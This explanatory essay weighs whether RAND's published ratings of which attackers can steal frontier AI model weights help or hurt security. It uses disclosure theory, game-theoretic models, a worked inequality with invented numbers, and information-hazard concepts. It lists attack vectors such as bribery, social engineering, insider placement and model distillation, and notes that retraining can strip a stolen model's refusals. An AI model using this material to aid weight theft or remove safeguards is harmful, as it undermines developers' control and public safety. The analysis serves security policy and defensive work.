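# Should Ratings of Which Attackers Can Steal AI Model Weights Be Published?

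## What is a feasibility table, and what has been published?

A feasibility table rates how likely different kinds of attacker are to succeed with different methods of attack. The tables discussed here cover the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each row is an attack vector, one way of getting closer to stealing the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting unpatched software. Each column is an attacker class, a group of attackers with similar resources. The number in each cell is a feasibility rating.

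The fullest public example is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. It rates 38 attack vectors for each of five attacker classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, giving 190 ratings in all. The report is meant for policymakers and security teams at AI developers, but RAND put it on its website, where attackers can read it too. A table like this might help a company find gaps in its defences, but it might also help an attacker choose which gaps to exploit. The case for or against publishing one depends largely on which effect is bigger.

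The usual term for the worry is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A mistaken rating is therefore not an information hazard in this sense, although it could still mislead a defender. Much useful knowledge meets the definition because it carries some risk of harm, so calling a feasibility table an information hazard does not settle whether RAND should have published it.

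### Why model weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, plus years of work on algorithms, and the weights are the result. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models when they wrote. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which they put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

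The thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers limit misuse partly by monitoring what customers ask and partly by training the model to refuse certain requests. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, explained why neither measure works after a theft. The developer can't monitor a model that someone else runs on their own machines, and further training can remove the refusals. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would lose its value when the next generation arrived. Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. A country competing for economic advantage wants the newest model, though even an older one might save it years. For someone who wants to do something terrible with a model that is capable of it, the release of a better one a few months later makes no difference.

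Weights are also easier to protect than other things a developer might want to keep secret. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full, so a company can realistically restrict and monitor the copies. This is why RAND chose to focus on defending weights.

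RAND mentions two leaks of capable models, neither much like the thefts in the table. Meta's original Llama leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024 under the name Miqu. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving Llama to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it anyway, and that Mistral had distributed its model fairly freely to clients before an employee of one client uploaded it. Neither leak required an attacker to overcome serious defences. The ratings therefore rely on what attackers have done to other kinds of computer system, and on expert judgement about how far that experience applies to AI companies.

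### What counts as an attack vector

Nevo and colleagues limited the 38 vectors to steps that directly help an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them and copy them out. They left out attacks with other aims, such as corrupting a model's training data.

They sorted the vectors into nine categories. Four categories, containing 15 vectors, cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth contains five vectors specific to AI, such as model distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The other four categories contain 18 vectors. Seven of these involve physical access to buildings or equipment, including by military takeover. Five involve people, for example through bribery or extortion. Three go through suppliers, and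 three use unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps.

RAND's team listed a vector for one of three reasons. For most vectors, the team found public evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system. It added a few others, mainly AI-specific ones, because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely. It also added a small number of advanced vectors that some states use, because several experts testified that real cases existed, although there was no public evidence of them. This last group is relevant to the argument about publication because RAND was also publishing a judgement that rests partly on what insiders know, while for most rows it was organising facts that were already public.

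### The five attacker classes

Nevo and colleagues call their attacker classes operational capacity categories and number them OC1 to OC5. They define each class by the attackers' resources and give it a short title only as an illustration.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
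| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
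| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The budget ceiling rises a millionfold from the first class to the last, in uneven steps. It grows tenfold between OC1 and OC2 and a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and each class includes the abilities of all those below it.

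OC3 groups disgruntled researchers inside the company, who have little money and may know nothing about hacking, with criminal gangs, which have money and skill but start without inside access. RAND put them together because defending against either takes roughly the same investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. OC4 and OC5 differ mostly in the priority a state gives the operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations in a year, but only a handful at OC5. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo compared the two classes to a country's army and its special forces. RAND kept the same five classes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists 44 attack vectors against a different target, the know-how behind AI models.

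Each attacker class has a matching security level, defined as the protection needed to thwart it. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading states. An SL5 system is defined more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. RAND used the feasibility ratings to help decide which protective measures belong at each level.

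### What a rating measures

Ratings run from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Nevo and colleagues describe a vector rated 1 as "likely infeasible" for the class of attacker in question, which is a loose use of "infeasible" because the chance of success could be as high as one in five.

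It is easy to misunderstand which event the probability refers to. RAND gave its experts a set of definitions so that they would all answer the same question.

The victim is an average technology company, not a particular AI developer, and has only the security that anyone can readily obtain, equivalent to SL1. However, if a vector consists of defeating a specific defence, the experts were to assume that the company has that defence. A company with much stronger protection than SL1 should expect lower numbers in many rows, but the table does not show how much lower.

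An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several further attacks are still needed to get them. Running code on a random office device with no useful permissions would not count. A rating of 5 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a model. Multiplying the ratings along a chain of attacks would not give the chance of a complete theft either, because each rating already takes into account whether the attacker can carry out the earlier attacks, so those attacks would be counted twice.

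On this definition, an attack succeeds only if the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. Willingness matters most for the violent vectors. Armed break-in gets only a 2 for OC4, a class that includes intelligence agencies with trained people and legal cover. That low rating is probably due in part to unwillingness, which can change faster than ability.

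A rating also describes a single operation. If several attackers try, or one attacker tries several times, the chance that at least one attempt works is higher. For *n* independent attempts with probability *p* each, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Five attempts at 20 percent each, the top of the "likely infeasible" band, give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop the next, so the true figure is usually lower. Still, a row of 1s is less reassuring for a company with many enemies than for one with few.

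The report is inconsistent about which attacker its ratings describe. The note under the table describes the chance that "a single arbitrary actor" from a class succeeds, but the box of definitions specifies the actor in that class most capable of the attack. These can differ a lot, especially in OC3, where the person best placed to pass on a company's secrets may be an employee, while the person best placed to find a new software flaw is more likely a criminal specialist. The box is the better guide because the experts had its definitions in front of them when they gave their views. On that reading, the OC3 column is a composite of the most capable actors for each row rather than a description of any single attacker.

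Most of the ratings for states assume a foreign government acting in secret. RAND warns that a developer will have a significantly harder time protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

### How RAND arrived at the numbers

RAND's main evidence was interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Six were government specialists in national security information security, and six were prominent figures from the security industry. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two were specialists in insider threats. The group had strong expertise in how AI companies defend themselves. Probably fewer of them had direct knowledge of what states can do at their best, though Nevo told Rodriguez and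 Harris that some of those consulted worked on the offensive side.

The experts first gave their own estimates using the definitions above. RAND then showed them tentative ratings and asked what was wrong. Finally, it held workshops where experts could debate the ratings, and adjusted them again. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on ratings they thought were mistaken, so any given row reflects fewer than 32 opinions, perhaps far fewer.

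Each published figure is what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. They did not use arithmetic means because some experts gave a range, or a remark instead of a number. This was a sensible way to handle such answers, but it hides how much the experts disagreed. A 3 on which everyone agreed looks the same as a 3 halfway between people who said 1 and people who said 5.

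The team disregarded an expert's claim that a vector was infeasible for a class of attackers if there were known cases of such attackers using it. This rule is hard to fault, but it pushes ratings up a little. One documented success is enough to refute "infeasible", whereas refuting "easy" would take a long record of failures, and failed attacks by states seldom become public. RAND was instead concerned that the ratings might be too low. It reasoned that capable states surely have methods nobody else knows about, that most of their operations never come to light, and that a state that has already paid to develop a technique can reuse it cheaply.

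The report describes where the experts disagreed in prose, not cell by cell. Their views were fairly close on conventional computer intrusion but varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes to data. Opinions were especially mixed on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electricity use, and on direct access at scale to zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the security community do not yet know of. The experts mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were.

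The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, at the extremes, some experts thought standard industry practice already protects a company against the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thought the record clearly refutes the first view. The second seemed overstated to him because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. That leaves a wide range between the two views, so the columns for OC4 and OC5, which interest governments most, have the weakest support.

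### What the ratings look like

Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, has the highest ratings in the table, at 3-4-5-5-5 from OC1 to OC5. Even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days is rated as having a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress against an average technology company. Exploiting software flaws that already have a fix is rated slightly lower, at 3-4-4-5-5. Security professionals would expect both sets of ratings.

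Bribes and cooperation are rated 1-1-4-4-5. The rating jumps at OC3, where the budget reaches $1 million and the attackers first include insiders. Direct access to zero-days at scale is rated 1-1-2-4-5, with the largest rise one class later, between criminals and states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that one reason for this gap is that states can make rules. Chinese regulations, for example, require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government. Side-channel attacks are rated 1-1-1-2-3, so even a state's top-priority operation has only about an even chance of success. This is also one of the rows on which the experts disagreed most.

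RAND counts a vector as feasible for a class of attacker if its rating is above 1. That makes 10 of the 38 vectors feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is between OC2, the lone professional, and OC3, the crime syndicate or insider. States differ from criminals less in how many vectors are feasible for them than in how reliably those vectors work. Twenty vectors are rated 5 for OC5, compared with two for OC3.

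Some vectors do separate states from everyone else, and Nevo and colleagues single them out as ones that may not be on the radar of many companies. They count eight that have a 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than a 1 for OC4 or OC5. The table itself has nine, listed here with their ratings for the two state classes:

| Attack vector | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage attacks | 3 | 5 |
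| Evasion of physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of hardware security | 2 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors in the access control system | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |

Military takeover is the likely source of the discrepancy. It is the only vector with a 1 for OC4, so counting the vectors that first score above 1 at OC4 gives eight. The report's summary gives a looser figure, "about a dozen", for vectors that states can probably carry out and others probably cannot. A less strict cut-off, 2 or lower for OC3 and 4 or higher for OC5, gives a similar count of eleven.

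Whether the number is eight or nine matters little, since few companies plan to defend against an army. It matters more that seven of the nine rows belong to categories on which the experts' answers varied widely. The exceptions are backdoors and model extraction, and for model extraction the experts agreed that they were unsure. So the part of the table from which a company might learn something new about states is also the part where a single number hides the most disagreement.

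The ratings estimate what was feasible in 2024. RAND put an asterisk against seven vectors whose nature it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors. One of those five, model distillation, is rated 1-1-2-2-3. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on it, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had drawn billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024, and it reports that companies doing this develop their own models faster and for less money. A distilled model imitates the original and does not contain its weights, but RAND counted mimicry as part of the threat. These six successes suggest that the rating is now too low, though they don't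 refute a rating of 2, which concerns a single operation and is compatible with many unreported failures. They also suggest that anyone using the table in late 2026, whether to defend a model or to steal one, should trust its AI-specific rows least.

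## When does disclosure help security, in theory?

There are maxims both for and against publishing a feasibility table. Computer security specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a defence is weak if it works only while attackers don't know about it. The armed forces say "loose lips sink ships", a Second World War slogan. Each is good advice in its own field, but neither was meant for threat assessments.

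### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

The maxim about obscurity comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Cryptographers still use one of them, which Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates as "The method must not need to be kept secret", and no harm should follow if the enemy obtains it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, restated it more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system." All the secrecy should lie in the key, a value that users can change, because an army can replace a lost key far more easily than a cipher that all its units use. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that methods get out through mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering.

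Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about design, though it is sometimes taken for an argument in favour of publishing. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that designers must treat the method as public while they create it but need not publish it. In *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that cryptographers do keep secrets but are careful about which ones they rely on. They can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from losing one. They can also calculate how hard it would be to guess a random key, which nobody can do for a secret method. A navy moving troops across an ocean cannot choose which secret to rely on, because the ship's route is the only one it can keep.

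One of the people who popularised the slogan thinks that many take it too far, and explains why in *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. The post accepts that secrecy makes an attacker work harder, and that the extra probing may give the attacker away. The mistake is to depend on secrecy as the main protection, because it is brittle and largely disappears once the secret is out.

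A feasibility table describes weaknesses of an average technology company, which are neither a method of protection nor a key. Many of these weaknesses can't be changed the way a key can. A developer that can reset every password overnight still can't replace every employee who might take a bribe. Kerckhoffs's principle does imply that a developer's security should not depend on attackers not having read RAND's report. But that would be sensible advice whether or not RAND had published the report, so it does not settle whether publishing was a good idea.

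### Swire's grid

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each maxim holds. He drafted a theory in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) and developed it in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He separated how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, two effects that the maxims conflate. Treating each as low or high gives four cases.

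| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The two maxims belong to opposite corners. Open-source programmers assume that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that having more people read the code will get it fixed. Publishing a map of a military base's booby traps would help attackers a lot and the base hardly at all. In the public domain case, disclosure makes little difference to anyone. In the information sharing case, defenders badly need information that attackers also want, so the obvious response is to try to tell only the defenders.

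Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. His example is a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but anyone who survives, or who sees the fall, will walk around it next time. So the value of hiding a defence depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share what they learn. In the 2004 article he combined these into the "uniqueness" of a defence, which is high when every attack is effectively the first.

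Much of computer security has low uniqueness. The same firewall product protects thousands of companies, hackers can probe it from anywhere with little effort, and one who finds a way through can tell the others within hours. When Swire wrote his draft, the American military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A trap won't stay hidden for long under those conditions. Defenders can restore some of the surprise by moving the traps, which is roughly what changing passwords does. Surveillance is an exception, even on computers, because a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is.

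The security experts Swire interviewed told him that knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow a script they don't understand and get stuck when a step fails. He advised defenders to assume that a determined and competent enemy knows about any flaw they know about themselves. Secrecy therefore helps more against the weaker attacker classes than against the strongest states, provided the weaker attackers could use the information at all.

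Disclosure helps defenders more when many outsiders need the information, when there is no reliable way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to act. An army can identify its own soldiers and give them orders, so it gains little from public disclosure. Disclosure also does little good if defenders have already fixed everything they can. Swire's example was the periods when the best codebreakers could break the best codemakers' ciphers, so admitting a cipher's weakness would only have brought more attacks. The OC5 column of RAND's table raises a similar problem, because SL5 protection was not yet achievable when RAND wrote.

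### What Swire's critics said

In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack liked Swire's paper but doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attacker needs weeks to work something out. Shostack also noted that attackers trade information in an underground market whose quality outsiders can't easily judge. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard, but added that there is less reason to withhold anything if attackers need only adequate information and can work out the rest by trial and error.

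Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, was harsher. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, he called the paper "academic fluff" and said that analogies between physical and computer security don't work. He attacked an example in which a program has twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze for good. Swire thought this would deter a hacker who had only one copy. In *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire asked where the flaw was, since he had meant to show how much easier probing becomes when an attacker can try repeatedly. The flaw was that whoever controls the machine can restore the program to its earlier state as often as they like, so one copy is enough. Swire then admitted the example could be better written, but noted that attackers sometimes lack continuous access to a program on someone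 else's system. He also thought Aitel had conceded the main point, that the number of attempts is what makes computers different.

Aitel disagreed in his next post, complaining that Swire used "attack" to mean both studying a program to find its flaws and breaking into somebody's network. He added that the paper never defined when secrecy counts as "effective" and made no testable claims.

These complaints are fair, though they weaken the model more as science than as a way of sorting cases. Aitel's distinction is especially useful for feasibility tables. An attacker can buy a common firewall and study it for months without anyone noticing, so keeping its flaws secret delays attackers only a little. Nobody can study a particular AI company's guards or hiring process that way, because each attempt to get past them carries some risk of exposure. Lessons from one company also transfer only partly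 to another. Uniqueness is therefore higher for the rows about people and buildings than for those about software. But this matters mainly for a company deciding whether to describe its own guards, since RAND's table doesn't describe any particular company's.

### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether AI researchers should copy the norms of computer security. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics objected that malicious actors would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. These are also the standard arguments for disclosing software flaws.

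Shevlane and Dafoe broke Swire's two effects into parts. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge without publication, which they call "counterfactual possession", or if they lack the skill or resources to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders also gain less if they already had the knowledge. Otherwise, their benefit depends on how many people work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

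These tests favor disclosure for software flaws but count against it for mechanical locks. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it automatically to millions of machines. But when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock problem, because it exploits social habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

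That conclusion concerns attacks that use AI, whereas a feasibility table covers attacks on AI companies, so it doesn't transfer directly. The test of whether a weakness can be fixed still applies, with mixed results. Companies can often counter ordinary computer intrusion by patching or reconfiguring something. Weaknesses that involve people, buildings or suppliers are more like the locks, in that they are harder to fix. But a new lock design has to reach every landlord, whereas only a small number of companies hold the weights of leading models. Those companies can act without waiting for the rest of society to change, although the fixes may still be expensive.

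Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They thought each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, RAND could not justify publishing its table because another institute might have produced one, though it could still argue that capable attackers had already worked out the contents for themselves.

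### Models of a defender who knows its own weak points

A company that knows where it is weak can reveal the weakness through its own actions, a problem that Swire's grid leaves out. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models this as a signalling game. Only the defender knows how vulnerable each site is. It spends its budget first, and the attacker sees the spending before choosing a target. Extra guards at the weakest site reduce the loss from an attack there, but they may also reveal which site that is.

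A defender that spends more on its vulnerable sites may reveal which ones they are. If an extra dollar reduces risk by no more at a very vulnerable site than at a safer one, secrecy generally matters more. The defender then spends in the same pattern however vulnerable its sites are, so an attacker can't learn from the spending which sites are vulnerable. If an extra dollar reduces risk more at vulnerable sites, protecting them may be worth the risk of revealing them.

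Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, read Powell's result as a form of secrecy and as part of a wider pattern. In earlier models where the attacker already knew everything relevant about the defender, honest disclosure did at least as well as secrecy. When the defender had private information, secrecy or even deception could do better, because a weak defender could pass for a strong one. Zhuang and colleagues extended this to repeated rounds and found cases where secrecy did better even though honest disclosure cost less to carry out. However, if the attacker could see each round's defences by the start of the next, a weak defender could pass for a strong one only once. Their numerical examples, with a single attacker and two possible types of defender, show that secrecy can do better than disclosure but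 don't establish how often it does.

These results give a developer reason not to publish ratings of its own defences, but they apply much less to RAND's table, which reveals no single developer's private information.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, came closer to RAND's position by asking when a government should release information that terrorists might use. Their simplest model has one target. Releasing information about its weaknesses makes the attacker more likely to know about them, but usually makes an attack less likely to succeed, because others can help defend the target. In an invented example, release ensures that the attacker knows about the weaknesses and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 50 to 35 percent. Release then lowers the overall risk from 40 to 35 percent if the attacker already had an 80 percent chance of knowing, but raises it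 from 15 to 35 percent if that chance was only 30 percent. The break-even point is a 70 percent chance.

With several targets, better defence of one can push the attacker towards another, perhaps one that the government values more. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) found a similar effect among companies. Well-protected companies can deter attackers by advertising their strength, since attackers who are after money tend to move on to weaker targets. Part of the benefit to the companies that advertise is therefore a loss to those weaker targets.

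Shapiro and Siegel concluded that openness is often the better policy, more often than officials believed. This conclusion rests heavily on their assumption that society can usually make better use of released information than terrorists can. That seems reasonable when a whole country's researchers are working against a small underground group, but it is less obvious when the attacker is a major state's intelligence service and the defender is one company. They also assumed that the government wants what is best for society. A developer's motives are more mixed. Swire (2006) recognised this in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, where he treated the competitive effects of disclosure separately from its effects on security. A company might keep quiet about its defences to hide them from thieves, or because they would embarrass it in front of customers.

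### The trade-off as an inequality

All of these models compare an added loss with an avoided one, and it helps to write the comparison down. For one attacker class, let *N* be the number of attempts to steal weights in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from a success. The expected loss is then *N* × *p* × *D*. Publication may raise the number of attempts by Δ*N* and the chance of success by Δ*p*. Before any defender reacts, the added loss is

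Added loss = Σ [(*N* + Δ*N*) × (*p* + Δ*p*) − *N* × *p*] × *D*

where Σ means the sum over all attacker classes. Now suppose that developers who receive a share *f* of the attempts improve their defences because of the table, and that this cuts the chance of success against them by a proportion *r*, which differs by attacker class.

Avoided loss = Σ *f* × *r* × (*N* + Δ*N*) × (*p* + Δ*p*) × *D*

Publication reduces expected losses from theft if

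Avoided loss > Added loss

Both sides of the inequality include only changes caused by publication, so a state that already knew everything in the table adds nothing to the loss, and a company that was going to fix the problem anyway adds nothing to the benefit. The inequality leaves out the cost of the new defences, any shift of attacks towards companies that did not improve, and anything policymakers might do with the table.

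The numbers below are invented. RAND's ratings can't supply *p*, since they don't measure the chance of a complete theft.

| Attacker class | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per theft | Expected loss | Cut in success (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 100, rising to 110 | 0.1%, unchanged | $100 million | $10 million, rising to $11 million | 50% |
| OC3 | 20, rising to 22 | 2%, rising to 2.2% | $500 million | $200 million, rising to $242 million | 30% |
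| OC4 and OC5 | 10, unchanged | 10%, unchanged | $1 billion | $1,000 million, unchanged | 5% |

In the example, crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) are in the Goldilocks zone. Amateurs try a little more often but no more successfully, and states learn nothing. The added loss is $43 million a year, nearly all of it from this OC3 group.

If the developers who act on the table receive 20 percent of the attempts, the avoided loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 11 + 0.3 × 242 + 0.05 × 1,000), or about $26 million, and publication causes a net loss of about $17 million a year. If they receive 40 percent, the avoided loss is about $51 million and publication has a net benefit. The break-even share is about 34 percent.

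In this example, whether publishing helps or harms security depends on how defenders respond. Doubling *f*, or doubling *r* for every class, reverses the result. Halving the rise in attempts or in the chance of success does not reverse it, nor does halving or doubling the damage for any one class. Multiplying all the damages by the same factor can never reverse it, because both sides of the comparison grow by that factor. So the fact that a theft would be catastrophic makes it more important to get the decision right, but is not by itself an argument against publishing.

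The example is also sensitive to the assumption that states learn nothing from the table. If the table raised their chance of success from 10 to 10.5 percent, the added loss would more than double, to $93 million, and the break-even share would rise to about 71 percent. A small gain for the most dangerous attackers can outweigh a larger gain for the others. If attackers can use the table at once but developers need a year to respond, the first year brings the added loss and none of the benefit.

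### Where a feasibility table belongs in the grid

Most of RAND's table seems to belong in the top row of Swire's grid, where disclosure gives attackers little help. Most of the attack vectors were already public, and the table neither explains how to carry out an attack nor identifies a vulnerable company. It belongs in that row's open source cell if developers, who are the defenders here, act on it, and in the public domain cell if they don't.

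The choice of row is fairly firm for the well-documented vectors, but less so for the few that RAND included on the word of experts with inside knowledge, since learning that a method is real may help a state that hasn't tried it. Those vectors may belong in the information sharing cell, or in the military cell if developers can do nothing about them. The ratings complicate the choice further, because an attacker who knows all 38 vectors may still gain from seeing them compared.

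The choice of column is much less certain, because it depends on how developers behave, not on what RAND's table contains. Swire's conditions give some support to each column. Only a few companies hold the most valuable weights, so RAND could have identified them and sent them the table privately, as an army would. But nobody can order all of them to act on it, and suppliers and smaller developers might need it too.

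A place in the top row does not guarantee that publication is safe, either. In the invented example, the table raised expected losses by less than 4 percent, which most people would call little help to attackers. Publication still did net harm when the developers who responded faced only a fifth of the attempts.

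## What could an attacker learn from a public feasibility table?

A public feasibility table helps an attacker if it lets them do something they could not have done, or not as cheaply, without it. This marginal gain depends on both the material and the reader. Some parts of a report like RAND's list familiar methods, while others contain new expert judgements, and the readers include both hobbyists and intelligence services. A sceptic might object that the table would guide thieves, and the standard reply is that attackers already know what it contains, but neither claim holds for every part of such a report or for every reader.

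### What each part of RAND's report adds

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

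The list of 38 attack vectors is at most an idea hazard, and for most vectors a weak one, since attackers would think of methods such as bribery without RAND's help. Nevo and colleagues expected most security experts to find most of the list familiar, and they drew on public catalogues, including one of attacks on AI systems from the American nonprofit MITRE. The exceptions are the few vectors that RAND included because experts testified to real cases that had never become public. Bostrom points out that showing something to be possible can help others achieve it. Where RAND had no direct evidence to cite, it gave analogous cases, so a careful reader could probably guess which rows depend on testimony.

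An appendix describes each vector, and the report gives hundreds of real examples. This part comes closest to a data hazard. But RAND found its examples in sources such as press reports, academic papers and official documents, so a reader mainly saves the time of collecting them. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that even this carries a risk, because each new citation of a public hazard makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find. It omits some of its own citations for this reason. The argument is strong where the details would let one person cause mass harm, but much weaker for a reference to a news story about a break-in at Google or Microsoft, two of the victims that RAND names.

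The argument that attackers already know this information does not fully apply to the ratings, because RAND produced them specially for its report. The ratings are mainly an attention hazard. Bostrom argues that because there are countless ways of doing harm, an adversary "faces a vast search task", which becomes easier if someone points out the most promising ways. He adds that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. An attacker can use a feasibility table this way, choosing what to try from the same ranking that helps a company decide what to fix.

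RAND's notes on expert disagreement could also pose a "signalling hazard", Bostrom's term for the risk that a communication gives away something about the sender. The notes show where defenders are unsure, for example about side-channel attacks and what the most capable states can do. An attacker might infer that companies are less likely to have paid for defences in those areas. That would be a guess, since a security team that is unsure about a threat may defend against it anyway.

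The table also poses a template hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk of giving others a model to copy. An intelligence service could keep RAND's rows and definitions, replace the average company with a particular AI developer, and have its own experts do the rating. The result would be much more useful to the service than the public table. But a service that can do this well could also have written its own list of rows, so RAND has saved it only a small part of the work.

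### The al-Zawahiri memo

The strongest historical evidence that talk about feasibility can attract an enemy's attention comes from al-Qaeda. After the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They contained a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of" biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make.

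This is very close to Bostrom's attention hazard. The science was public. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject, and he attached a list of further reading that included articles from the journal *Science*. The enemy's public statements added the opinion that such weapons were within reach. Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

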